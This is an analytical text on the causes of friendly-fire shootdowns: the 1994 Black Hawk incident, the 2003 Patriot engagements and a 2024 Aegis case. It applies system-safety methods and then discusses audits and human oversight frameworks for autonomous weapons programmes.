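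The helicopter crews were on the wrong radio frequency, but correcting this apparent pilot error would not have been enough to let them talk to the fighter pilots. The fighters' radios jumped between frequencies many times a second to defeat jamming. One helicopter had an older, incompatible version of the radio. The other had the right version, but Air Force headquarters would not provide the codes to synchronize it because some Army helicopters could not use them. The fighter pilots would also have had to switch their radios to a plain mode, but the Black Hawk was not on their list of aircraft that required this.

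One level up, the radar controller in contact with the helicopter crews never told them to change frequency. At the level above that, the task force commander testified that his staff had described the use of the other frequency to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the new radios. The crews' apparent error was therefore what headquarters wanted. The control failure was that nobody passed this decision on to whoever wrote the fighter pilots' instructions.

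The remedy depends on where the analyst stops tracing causes. Telling helicopter crews to change frequency would have left them unable to talk to the fighters. New radios would have solved that problem, but the next uncoordinated change could have caused another. Examining headquarters suggests making someone responsible for checking the two services' instructions against each other.

The evidence for the safety measure is thin, however. Piper learned of it by attending the public hearings, and the official report, the GAO review and Snook's book all leave it out. Leveson sees the omission as an example of what investigators miss when they neglect the higher levels. But it also leaves this part of the analysis dependent on the word of a commander who was himself under investigation.

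The wrong code has a similar history. About two years earlier, someone on the Air Force staff had introduced a separate code for the zone. Messengers delivered daily orders containing the new code to units at Incirlik, the main air base in Turkey. The Army's helicopter crews at another base received an electronic version that did not mention the new code, so they used the wrong one in the zone.

### What the fighter pilots believed

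The F-15 pilots had good reason to expect no friendly helicopters. Under the standing orders, coalition aircraft had to stay out of the zone until fighters had searched it, and nobody had told these pilots that headquarters had made an exception for helicopters. The timetable they carried showed them as the first flight of the day. The daily orders mentioned the Black Hawks but gave no departure time, only "as required". Just before the pilots entered the zone, the airborne commander told them he had nothing new to report. Leveson suggests they may simply have believed what everyone had told them. People are slow to revise a process model, especially when the evidence against it is ambiguous.

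The pilots got poor visual feedback about the helicopters. The lead pilot passed them at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side, and testified that he had only three glimpses of less than 1.25 seconds each. In his last recognition training, 5% of the slides showed helicopters. The Army had taken its training photographs from the ground, and none showed a Black Hawk with the extra fuel tanks that made these two resemble Hinds. When the accident board had other pilots repeat the pass, they could not identify the Black Hawks or see any of the six American flags on each one.

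This explains the mistaken identification better than it explains the decision to fire. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm what he had seen, and the wingman answered "tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. Neither pilot made a second pass. The mission director, the airborne commander's superior on the ground, told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. The task force commander attributed the pilots' haste partly to rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had the operation's only previous fighter kill and were due 10 to 15 minutes later.

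CAST can still attribute mistakes to the people who made them, and Leveson lists these failings as the pilots' own. But she also asks what the level above had done about them. Headquarters had held a safety meeting early that year because it knew of close calls and other incidents involving F-15 pilots. The task force commander had repeatedly asked for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, which might have improved supervision. Another general told him that none was available, and he did not get one until after the shootdown.

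### Who was tracking the helicopters

The radar controllers knew that the helicopters were in the zone, but had not clearly agreed on who should follow them. The head of the radar crew testified that nobody was specifically responsible for monitoring helicopters there. The surveillance officer thought her job was to track aircraft south of the 36th parallel. Other controllers thought her job was to track unknown aircraft everywhere, as Air Force regulations required.

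The controller handling traffic to and from the zone was supposed to hand each aircraft over at the border to a separate controller responsible for aircraft inside. Crews had stopped doing this for helicopters because most flew only to Zakhu, and it was easier for the first controller to keep them than to hand them over and take them back a short time later. This shortcut, a clear case of drift, caused no trouble until the helicopters flew on to Irbil, still under a controller who thought they were near the border.

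The helicopter pilots had told him they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", the code names for Zakhu and Irbil, but he did not know what the names meant and did not look them up. After the shootdown, he found the list of code names in another part of the aircraft.

The last reminders of the helicopters then disappeared from the controllers' screens:

- The helicopters flew into the mountains, and their radar and transponder signals faded. The computer kept moving their symbol at the last known speed and direction.
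- The surveillance officer placed an arrow at their last known position on the screen of the senior director, who supervised the controllers. He did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds.
- The F-15s entered the zone. A minute later, the controller removed the helicopters' symbol.
- After another minute, the lead pilot reported a radar contact. The controller responsible for the zone replied "clean there", meaning that he saw nothing.

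Three minutes later, the pilot called again and heard "hits there", which meant something was on the radar. The reply for an aircraft known to be friendly would have been "paint there".

The senior director later explained that the controllers had assumed the helicopters had landed. They did not want to mislead commanders on the ground by leaving a symbol in the wrong place. That was a reasonable concern, but an approximate position would have been much more useful to the fighter pilots than none.

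The crew was also poorly prepared. Its members were working together for the first time that day, after one simulator session instead of the required two. Some had missed that session, and the simulator's list of friendly aircraft omitted Black Hawks. Headquarters had foreseen that crews trained in the United States would not know local practice, so two instructors flew with the crew. During the shootdown, one was taking a break in the galley and the other was asleep. It is uncertain whether they would have helped. A crew member testified that one instructor had said of the helicopters, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them."

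### The commander nobody asked

The airborne commander was on the radar aircraft to provide the kind of supervision that people often want for autonomous weapons. Pilots had to report to him whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, and he could order them to stop. Headquarters had designed this reporting rule to slow the process down and allow time for checks.

A week before the shootdown, on 7 April, a different airborne commander told F-15 pilots to break off an interception because the Iraqi aircraft was outside the zone and might be bait for a trap. The pilots ignored him at first, then broke off. F-15 pilots later complained that he had interfered, and the director of air operations told their representative at a meeting that the airborne commander's word was final. GAO could not establish whether the wingman in the shootdown, who commanded the F-15 squadron, had attended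 that meeting.

On 14 April, the pilots reported to the radar controllers instead. The airborne commander overheard the pilots but did not intervene, because he expected them to ask him before firing. He testified that he took "engaged" to mean the pilots were going down for a closer look. He had a radar screen but did not know what its symbols meant.

The airborne commander had the authority to stop the attack, but he lacked the feedback and process model he needed to use it. The safeguard depended on the pilots asking for permission, and they acted before he realized a decision was necessary. The accident board quoted a former commander of the operation's air forces as saying that the airborne commander had no decision-making authority, but GAO found better evidence that he did. GAO also cautioned that nobody can be sure a direct call to him would have changed the outcome.

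An analyst can check an autonomous weapon for the same weakness. If a supervisor can stop an attack but the software decides when to alert her, her control depends on the software detecting when it might be wrong. The F-15 pilots were confident that they had identified Hinds and did not ask for help, and software that misidentified a target with high confidence would not alert the supervisor either.

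### Two headquarters and a missing post

The Army ran the helicopters from one headquarters and the Air Force ran the fighters from another. Only the task force commander had full authority over both. In September 1991, the task force sent home many of its ground troops and received more aircraft. In the reorganization, it abolished the post that handled communication between the two headquarters, and nobody set up another channel. Leveson and colleagues treat this as an example of a wider problem, in which one part of an organization changes without the parts that depend on it adapting.

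The missing link directly affected the flight. The helicopters were carrying senior officers to meet Kurdish leaders, and the task force commander had personally approved the trip the day before. That evening, the Army sent the destinations to the operation's communications centre, but the centre had no procedure for passing them to the Air Force staff who prepared the pilots' orders. The information had gone up to the commander and back down to the Army without ever reaching those staff.

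The F-16 squadrons knew about helicopter flights. Their pilots sometimes flew low and worried about collisions, so their staff collected the helicopter schedules from the communications centre. The F-15 squadron was across the street, but its pilots normally flew high and its staff had not thought they needed the schedules.

The task force commander did not know about these gaps, partly because of how he tried to stay informed. He flew as a passenger on the helicopters dozens of times, heard their pilots give positions in code names, and assumed the radar controllers were following them. He was also an F-16 pilot and went to F-16 briefings, where he saw the helicopters' flight times and assumed every squadron received them.

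Each flight and briefing gave him another reason to believe that coordination was working. The feedback he received was accurate, but it came from the helicopter crews, who were sending reports, and from the F-16 squadrons, who had gone to collect the schedules. Nobody had arranged a formal audit, which could have checked whether the controllers understood the code names or whether the F-15 pilots had the schedules. The operation had flown for over 1,000 days without a major accident, and that record gave little reason for an audit.

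### Other explanations

Leveson contrasts her analysis with the official one, which the US defence secretary summarized as four causes: mistaken identification by the pilots, the radar crew's failure to intervene, poor integration of the helicopters into the operation, and the failure of the identification equipment. She argues that reducing the accident to four causes and assigning blame keeps an organization from learning. Her criticism is somewhat unfair to the accident board. Its president began his account with the task force's failure to give clear guidance, and within a day of the shootdown, commanders had put helicopter flight times on the daily orders. The STAMP analysis mainly adds an explanation of why the guidance was unclear and why nobody noticed.

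Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) began as a doctoral dissertation and draws on organizational behaviour, the study of how people act in groups and institutions. He and Leveson agree on a good deal. Both describe services that had adapted separately until their habits no longer fitted together, and Snook calls the gradual separation of local practice from written rules "practical drift". They disagree more about what happened on the radar aircraft.

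| Question | Snook's explanation | Leveson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Why did one controller not tell the other about the helicopters? | A broken console forced him to move to another seat, away from his colleague | Controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat together, and he did not know where these were |
| Why did the crew coordinate badly? | They had never trained as a team | Experienced controllers and instructors were confused too, so the fault probably lay in the guidance from above |
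| Why did nobody correct the helicopters' code? | Crews tried to say as little as possible on the radio | Controllers had noticed the wrong code for months and could have raised it on the ground |

The two accounts could both be true, but they lead to different remedies. Snook's supports keeping crews together and encouraging them to speak up, while Leveson's supports written procedures for helicopters and someone to check that crews follow them. Her objection about the seat is strong because it rests on what controllers normally did. Her objection about teamwork is weaker, because crew members with poor guidance may need to know each other even better.

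Snook writes that there were no explicit procedures for controlling helicopters, but Piper quotes a manual that required crews to record a helicopter's position every five minutes over Turkey and every two minutes over Iraq. Leveson could not determine who was right from the public parts of the accident report. If Piper is right, the headquarters failed to enforce a rule that already existed, and writing another would do little good.

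### Testimony under threat of prosecution

Much of what investigators know about the final minutes comes from people who feared prison. On the day of the shootdown, the task force commander began a safety investigation, in which investigators promise witnesses confidentiality. The defence secretary then ordered a different kind of investigation, which makes more information public but also preserves evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action. According to GAO, commanders later investigated 14 officers for possible offences. Only the senior director went before a court-martial, which acquitted him.

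The wingman faced 26 counts of negligent homicide, and his hearing came to depend on the order of two radio calls. The lead pilot, testifying under immunity, said that the wingman had answered "tally two" before he announced the attack, so he took the reply as confirmation. The wingman said that the announcement came first and relieved him of the duty to identify the helicopters. There was no recording from the lead pilot's cockpit because he had forgotten to switch on the recorder. The accident board had concluded otherwise, but the hearing officer found the wingman's version more likely, and the charges were dropped.

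Both pilots' statements also changed. The wingman first told investigators that he had identified the helicopters as neither friendly nor hostile, but six months later he testified that he could identify them as Hinds. The lead pilot said on the day of the shootdown that the encrypted mode had shown a friendly aircraft. Nine days later, he said that the friendly response had lasted only a second and called it an anomaly. Such changes can come from memory alone or from legal advice, and an analyst cannot tell which caused these.

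This makes step 6 difficult, because it depends on knowing what people believed at the time. Leveson dismisses some of the controllers' reasons for not correcting the code as excuses from people facing jail, even though her method starts by assuming that people's actions made sense to them.

Her better solution is to look for findings that hold whichever witness is right. "Tally two" was an ambiguous answer whether it came before or after the announcement, so pilots needed a standard phrase for confirming an identification. The surveillance officer and the other controllers gave conflicting accounts of who was responsible for unknown aircraft in the zone, so an analyst can conclude that the crew had no shared understanding of the job without deciding whom to believe.

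## Tracing the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado

The F-15 pilots had looked at the Black Hawks before shooting them down. Nine years later, a US Army crew in Kuwait shot down the Tornado after seeing it only as a radar symbol that a computer had classified. The crew was operating a Patriot battery, a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches missiles to destroy them. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so it can act as an autonomous weapon system. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorize each launch.

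The shootdown happened at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. Two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile (one that homes in on radar signals) coming straight at the battery. The battery challenged it electronically and got no reply. The battery's crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF inquiry, says the battery's crew had complied with their rules of engagement for self-defence.

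Sources disagree on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The two estimates may start from different moments, but neither source explains its figure. Either way, the crew met two of the four conditions for a controller, since they had a goal and could hold their fire. They had no feedback that could distinguish a Tornado from a missile, so their process model was wrong. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft because, in the inquiry's view, the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

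### How a friendly jet came to look like a missile

The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile covered the many models available worldwide. They were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base could meet them if it did not identify itself. The RAF inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Coalition aircraft could identify themselves in an encrypted mode, Mode 4, or a simpler one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The codes normally came over a data link from battalion headquarters, but the battery had no link because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working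 apart from its headquarters, regardless of whether a person or the system was choosing the targets.

The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the cockpit display might not have shown. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, which could mean either that the equipment was working at take-off or that nobody checked it. There is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any identification challenge during the mission.

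The inquiry concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. If a power failure disabled all the Tornado's identification equipment, however, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either. Loading the codes would have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode 4. A reliable second check would have to be independent of the aircraft's transponder, such as confirmation from a headquarters that knew which flights were due back.

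### Seven controllers

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, applied CAST to the shootdown for a master's thesis that Leveson supervised. It starts from three hazards: a friendly aircraft was within range of the missile system, it was not correctly identified as friendly, and the system engaged it. From these come four constraints:

1. Friendly aircraft must be identified as friendly.
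2. Measures must ensure that nobody launches missiles at them.
3. If someone does, there must be a way to terminate the engagement.
4. Air and ground forces must coordinate all friendly activity.

The hazards are weaker than the constraints. McCarthy concedes that nobody can remove the first hazard, because aircraft and batteries have to share the airspace. The second is a cause rather than a hazard. By the standards of Leveson and Thomas's handbook, one hazard would have been enough: "A missile is flying towards a friendly aircraft."

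McCarthy's analysis then omits the third constraint. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) states that an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, but McCarthy does not ask how many seconds the crew had to do so or what could have prompted them. A timing check like the one for the infantry company's munition would have been useful here.

The table condenses McCarthy's findings for each controller, from the top of the control structure down.

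| Controller | Inadequate control | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Combined headquarters, Qatar | No adequate policy on missile criteria, identification checks or keeping aircraft and batteries apart | It believed that checks on the ground were enough |
| Air operations command, Saudi Arabia | Approach procedures for the air base ignored the Patriot positions | Little coordination with the land command |
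| Land operations command, Kuwait | Batteries did not get a full picture of friendly aircraft nearby | Liaison staff were in place but ineffective, for unclear reasons |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | It let the battery rely on Mode 4 alone and sent no narrower criteria | It may have thought Mode 4 was enough |
| RAF air wing | It checked only Mode 4, and only on the ground | It believed the cockpit would show any later fault |
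| Battery crew | They accepted the computer's classification | Their training, and the lack of any other information |
| Tornado crew | They did not identify themselves as friendly | They had no warning of the fault |

The explanations are less detailed at higher levels of command because McCarthy's only sources on the event were two public summaries of official investigations, which contain little about what anyone at headquarters was thinking. For example, McCarthy writes that operating the battery without its data link was a conscious decision, but neither summary records anyone making it. Perhaps the battery started operating without the link and nobody reconsidered. The Army needs a better rule for such decisions if a commander weighed the risk and accepted it, but if nobody considered the risk, it needs to make someone responsible for noticing it.

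The table also has no row for Patriot's computer, because McCarthy treats it as part of the physical equipment. For an autonomous weapon, this omits the most important controller. The computer had a process model, which consisted of the criteria someone had written for identifying a missile. Treating the computer as a controller would have extended the analysis to the people who programmed and tested it.

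### What the official investigations had already found

The British inquiry examined more than the battery crew's actions. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced its findings to Parliament, said that the shootdown had no single cause. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, and the routes and controls for aircraft.

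In the United States, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war and identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
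- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

Most of McCarthy's nine recommendations follow from these two investigations. They include a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure, approach procedures that account for missile batteries, narrower criteria, better coordination between air and land commands, and training for crews to recognize a wrong classification.

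CAST adds most when it links a known problem to a particular controller. The inquiry had found that the criteria were too broad. McCarthy found that battalion headquarters could have narrowed them by sending instructions by voice through the neighbouring battery, which the crew could then have typed in. The missing communications kit therefore does not fully excuse the failure to narrow the criteria. The radio relay was probably too slow for checking a target in the last minute, but headquarters could have used it to send settings hours or days earlier.

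The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to answer an identification challenge after take-off. McCarthy would repeat this check whenever a new authority takes control of the aircraft. McCarthy would also have someone check the codes against an independent source, because ground crew who load the wrong codes and then test with the same ones will not detect the error. McCarthy also recommends finding out why no unit had reported that the Tornado was not answering challenges, which the published British summary does not explain.

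### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board's figures provided the strongest argument against the way Patriot operated. In 30 days of operations, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,600 for each missile (the board rounds this to 4,000 to 1). With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of occasions when a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft. With that many opportunities, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

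Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in the war, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, or one for every 20,500 sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the coalition had flown only 410 sorties, the same error rate would have produced an expected 0.02 friendly aircraft shot down, and few people would have questioned the software. The calculation is only an illustration, since some flights never came near a battery and others passed several, but it shows how the same software can be well suited to one war and dangerous in another.

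Hawley instead expresses the problem as a fratricide rate of 18%, using the military term for killing one's own side. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

With so few cases, the percentage is very imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for 2 in 11 runs from about 2% to 52%. Even that range assumes that the engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions, which is false because commanders changed their procedures after the Tornado shootdown. The rate also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 98 missiles instead of nine and Patriot had still shot down two friendly aircraft, the rate would have been 2%, although the same number of people would have died. The figure is good evidence that the Army had a serious problem, but it can't be used to predict how often Patriot will hit friendly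 aircraft in another war. To predict that, an analyst would need to count the friendly flights within range of a battery.

### The order that fired a missile

The second shootdown shows how a safeguard can introduce a new hazard. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone readied them.

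Radar interference then produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the Patriot missile's seeker detected the F/A-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

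An STPA table would list the director's order in the column for giving a control action: "The director brings launchers to ready when the batteries are in automatic mode and the system has classified a false track as a missile." The order was harmless in semi-automatic mode, but the new procedure had made it an order to fire. The director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and doubted that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged a friendly aircraft.

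The Air Force responded by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for the units to get that approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of operation. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much damage the rule would have allowed.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

The two shootdowns led the Army to ask Hawley's laboratory for help. The general in charge of air-defence training described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team traced the problem back through 25 years of decisions about design, testing and staffing.

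A contractor's engineer had told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed for use at the edge of space in the opening of a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, in more crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely. The Army at first advised units against using automatic mode. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 then convinced the Army that it could trust the system, and over the following years it reduced the crews' experience and training.

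Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. According to Hawley, the developers assumed that operators would compensate for this, but nobody tested the assumption, and the crews' training never covered the weakness. The Army's own board found that training consisted of "rote drills" and neglected judgement. Operators who had never seen the system make a mistake had little reason to suspect one on the night of the shootdown.

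McCarthy's control structure covers the organizations that ran the war but leaves out the development hierarchy that STAMP places beside them: the manufacturer, the testers, the training school and the office that accepted the software. Hawley's report had been public for more than five years when McCarthy finished the thesis.

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some interest in showing that it should have listened to him. But the Army's board and the Defense Science Board also criticized the way crews had learned to rely on the system.

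Hawley's work also casts doubt on the most popular remedy, giving operators more control. The Defense Science Board wanted this, and McCarthy wanted crews to be able to override a wrong classification. Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then stepping in at the critical moment. When the Army later tested new Patriot software together with a coordination centre meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace, mistaken shootings like those of 2003 were still far too common. The test unit had been badly prepared, so the result is weak evidence of what an expert crew could do, but it does show that a new display and another layer of approval are not enough by themselves.

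By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question its classifications. But Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before, and that operators still moved to other posts before they became proficient.

### The same automation at sea

Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy cruisers, can do almost everything that Patriot can. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two function by function. Both can identify targets automatically or leave identification to the crew, and both can fire by themselves unless a person intervenes. However, the organizations that operated them had made different choices about what people should do.

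| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement, the default in 2002 guidance | Decisions by sailors |
| Identifying a target | Crews tended to accept the computer's answer | Several qualified sailors take part, even in an automatic mode |
| What training taught about the equipment | Trust it | It may be malfunctioning |

A control structure drawn from the equipment alone would look much the same for both systems. They differ in their crews' responsibilities and process models, which come from doctrine and training.

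The evidence does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. The Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and its crew misreported an airliner that the equipment had tracked correctly. Navy doctrine might not have saved the Tornado either. A 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns that identification equipment may fail and advises sending aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual tells sailors to assume that the contact is an enemy.

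In December 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a mistake much like the Patriot crew's. They mistook an F/A-18 returning to its carrier from a strike in Yemen for an incoming missile and shot it down (The Washington Times, 2025). They narrowly missed a second jet. Investigators blamed the captain most, whose decision they considered wrong given the information available to the crew as a whole. But they also found that people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's findings, as quoted by Janes, include too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" from the crew.

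The Navy had a tradition of human decision-making, but it still relied too heavily on its equipment, as Hawley found the Army did. An analyst who wants to know what role people really have in such a system should look at how the current crew trained, who they trained with, and how often they have seen the computer make a mistake.

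## Finding missing controllers in autonomous weapons programmes

After the Black Hawk shootdown, investigators found that nobody was responsible for keeping the Army's and the Air Force's headquarters in touch. An analyst can look for such gaps before a loss by taking each safety constraint from an STPA and asking who is responsible for enforcing it. If nobody is, a controller is missing. Otherwise, the analyst checks whether the controller has the four things any controller needs: a goal, the ability to act, feedback and a sound process model. A controller that lacks any of these is ineffective.

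Missing and ineffective controllers need different repairs. When a controller is missing, somebody has to take on its task. An ineffective controller already has the task, so assigning it again or disciplining the person does not fix the fault. The headquarters above the Patriot battery that had no data link was ineffective in this sense, and adding a second headquarters without a link would not have helped.

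### Running the audit

This table shows part of an audit of the infantry company's loitering munition.

| Safety constraint | Who enforces it | Condition that fails | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abort order must arrive while the munition can still turn away | The operator | Ability to act: she has no time to spare | Ineffective |
| Search areas must be places where nobody can get within the blast radius in 15 seconds | The brigade officer who sets them | Feedback: he sees counts of launches and hits, but nothing about who travels through the area | Ineffective |
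| Retrained software must recognize targets at least as well as the version it replaces | The manufacturer's test engineer | Process model: her test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures | Ineffective |
| The munition must not fly in conditions that its tests did not cover, such as snow | Nobody | – | Missing |
| A strike on something outside the target list must lead to a check of the software | Nobody | – | Missing |

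The second column should name a post that one person holds. An answer such as "the ministry" or "the chain of command" often means nobody has checked. If two people share a task, the analyst should interview them separately. The radar crew over Iraq had conflicting ideas about who tracked unknown aircraft, and a joint interview might have hidden that.

Job descriptions are poor evidence that a controller meets the four conditions. To test the goal, the analyst can ask the brigade officer what a good search area is. If he says "one with plenty of targets", he is pursuing a different goal from the one in the table. To test the ability to act, the analyst can time how long the person takes to act and check whether they may do so without permission. To test feedback, the analyst can follow one real report from the field and note whether and when it reached the controller. The process model is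 the hardest to test, because different jobs require different knowledge. Regan's Lieber Institute article points out that an engineer, a commander and an operator each need a different explanation of the same software. The analyst can describe a situation to each of them and ask what the weapon would do.

Rarely used powers need their own test. If brigade headquarters has not suspended the munition in two years, either nothing went wrong or nobody noticed. An exercise can show which by sending the headquarters invented reports of strikes on fire engines and checking whether anyone orders a suspension.

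The audit can find missing controllers only for the constraints on its list. STPA starts from the hazards of a weapon in use, so its lists tend to include few constraints on what should happen years before a launch or months after a strike. An analyst can add these using a framework that covers those periods.

### Three layers and three phases

Ilse Verdiesen, who works for the Dutch army, developed a model of control over autonomous weapons with the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen 2024) divides control into three layers. The technical layer is the weapon, the sociotechnical layer is the people who direct it, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise those people. Each layer needs control before, during and after deployment, which gives nine blocks. The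 table lists, by block, the instruments that Verdiesen found in use in the Netherlands.

| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Review of the mission for parliament |
| Sociotechnical | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | A forward air controller, who controls the release of weapons | After-action report, which goes through the military police to public prosecutors |
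| Technical | Setting for how much control people keep over the weapon | Guidance in flight, if the weapon has any | Assessment of the damage |

The blocks depend on each other. The mandate limits the rules of engagement, which limit the weapon's settings. Afterwards, information should flow back from the damage assessment to the after-action report and then to the mission review. The review should in turn shape the next mandate, but Verdiesen says this often doesn't happen, perhaps because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while a national government carries out the review. In the audit's terms, nobody is responsible for passing the review's lessons to whoever writes the next mandate.

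Verdiesen then replaces the conventional weapon with a fully autonomous one, which by the Dutch definition nobody can stop after launch. This creates two gaps in control. One is in the sociotechnical layer during deployment, where people still set the weapon's goal but the weapon selects the means, so nobody controls its specific actions. The company's munition falls outside this definition because it accepts abort orders, but an operator with too little time to send one is in much the same position.

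The other gap is in the governance layer during deployment, where no independent institution monitors what the weapon does. The same gap exists for ordinary weapons, where the Dutch military runs the targeting process itself and no outside body monitors it. Autonomy makes the gap more serious because it also removes a witness. The operator of an autonomous weapon may know only that she launched it, whereas a forward air controller can later describe why he released a bomb at a particular building.

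### Accountability and the missing monitor

In Verdiesen's framework, accountability is an actor's obligation to explain his conduct to a forum that can question him, judge his answer and impose consequences. The actor may be a commander, and the forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body. Verdiesen leaves out campaign groups and public opinion because they have no formal power to judge or punish. Accountability is one form of control, but many others don't involve it. For example, an order directs a soldier's conduct without requiring anyone to explain it later.

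An account can fail at any of the three layers. At the technical layer, it may be impossible to retrieve a record of what the weapon did. At the sociotechnical layer, the operator may have a record but lack the knowledge to interpret it. At the governance layer, there may be no institution that demands an explanation, even from people who could give a good one.

Without independent monitoring during deployment, a later forum has to rely on the account of the people it is judging. Suppose the company's munition dives at a fire engine. The after-action report records a rocket launcher, and the damage assessment finds only a long, burnt-out vehicle. If nobody outside the company kept the image from the start of the dive, prosecutors have little reason to open an inquiry. The published Dutch mission reviews state the rules of engagement and how often forces used their weapons, so this strike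 would appear only as one more use, and the people writing the next rules of engagement would learn nothing from it.

### The glass box

To fill both gaps, Verdiesen proposes a "glass box", a method that Aler Tubella and other computer scientists published in 2019 for monitoring opaque systems. The monitors leave the software closed and check only what goes in and what comes out. Verdiesen has two reasons for this. Manufacturers often keep their software secret, and the people who must act on the results may not have the training to understand it. The method has two stages, interpretation and observation, to which Verdiesen adds a review:

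1. **Interpretation.** Before deployment, the people involved turn a value into norms and the norms into requirements that someone can observe. Lawfulness, for example, includes obeying flight rules, which include staying below a certain height.
2. **Observation.** During deployment, the monitors test each requirement. Software might raise a flag when a drone leaves its planned route, while a person checks something less clear-cut. Slow checks can take place at random intervals.
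3. **Review.** Afterwards, a forum examines any violations, and its conclusions change the requirements for the next deployment.

The requirements apply to people as well as to the weapon, so monitors would also check whether someone obtained authorization for a flight. The requirements are valid for only one context, and a new place or purpose requires a new interpretation. Moving a weapon from desert to city would therefore give someone a reason to review them.

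Verdiesen illustrates the last stage with an invented case. An autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. It may attack when its facial recognition identifies members of an enemy group with 99% confidence. It detects three people behind a rock, aiming weapons at the soldiers, and attacks. A review later finds that the confidence was 100% for two of them and 97% for the third. The software had averaged the three figures, (100 + 100 + 97) / 3 = 99, when it should have tested each person separately. An auditor traces the fault to the written requirement, engineers correct it, and a legal committee reviews the weapon before it flies again.

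The case also shows how the method can fail, because the aircraft met its requirement as written and a monitor checking that requirement would have raised no flag. The error gets much worse with larger groups. If the software is 100% confident about 99 people and 0% confident about one, the average is also 99%. Such a mistake is made at the interpretation stage and carried into observation. The confidence scores are also the software's own estimates, which may be high when the identification is wrong.

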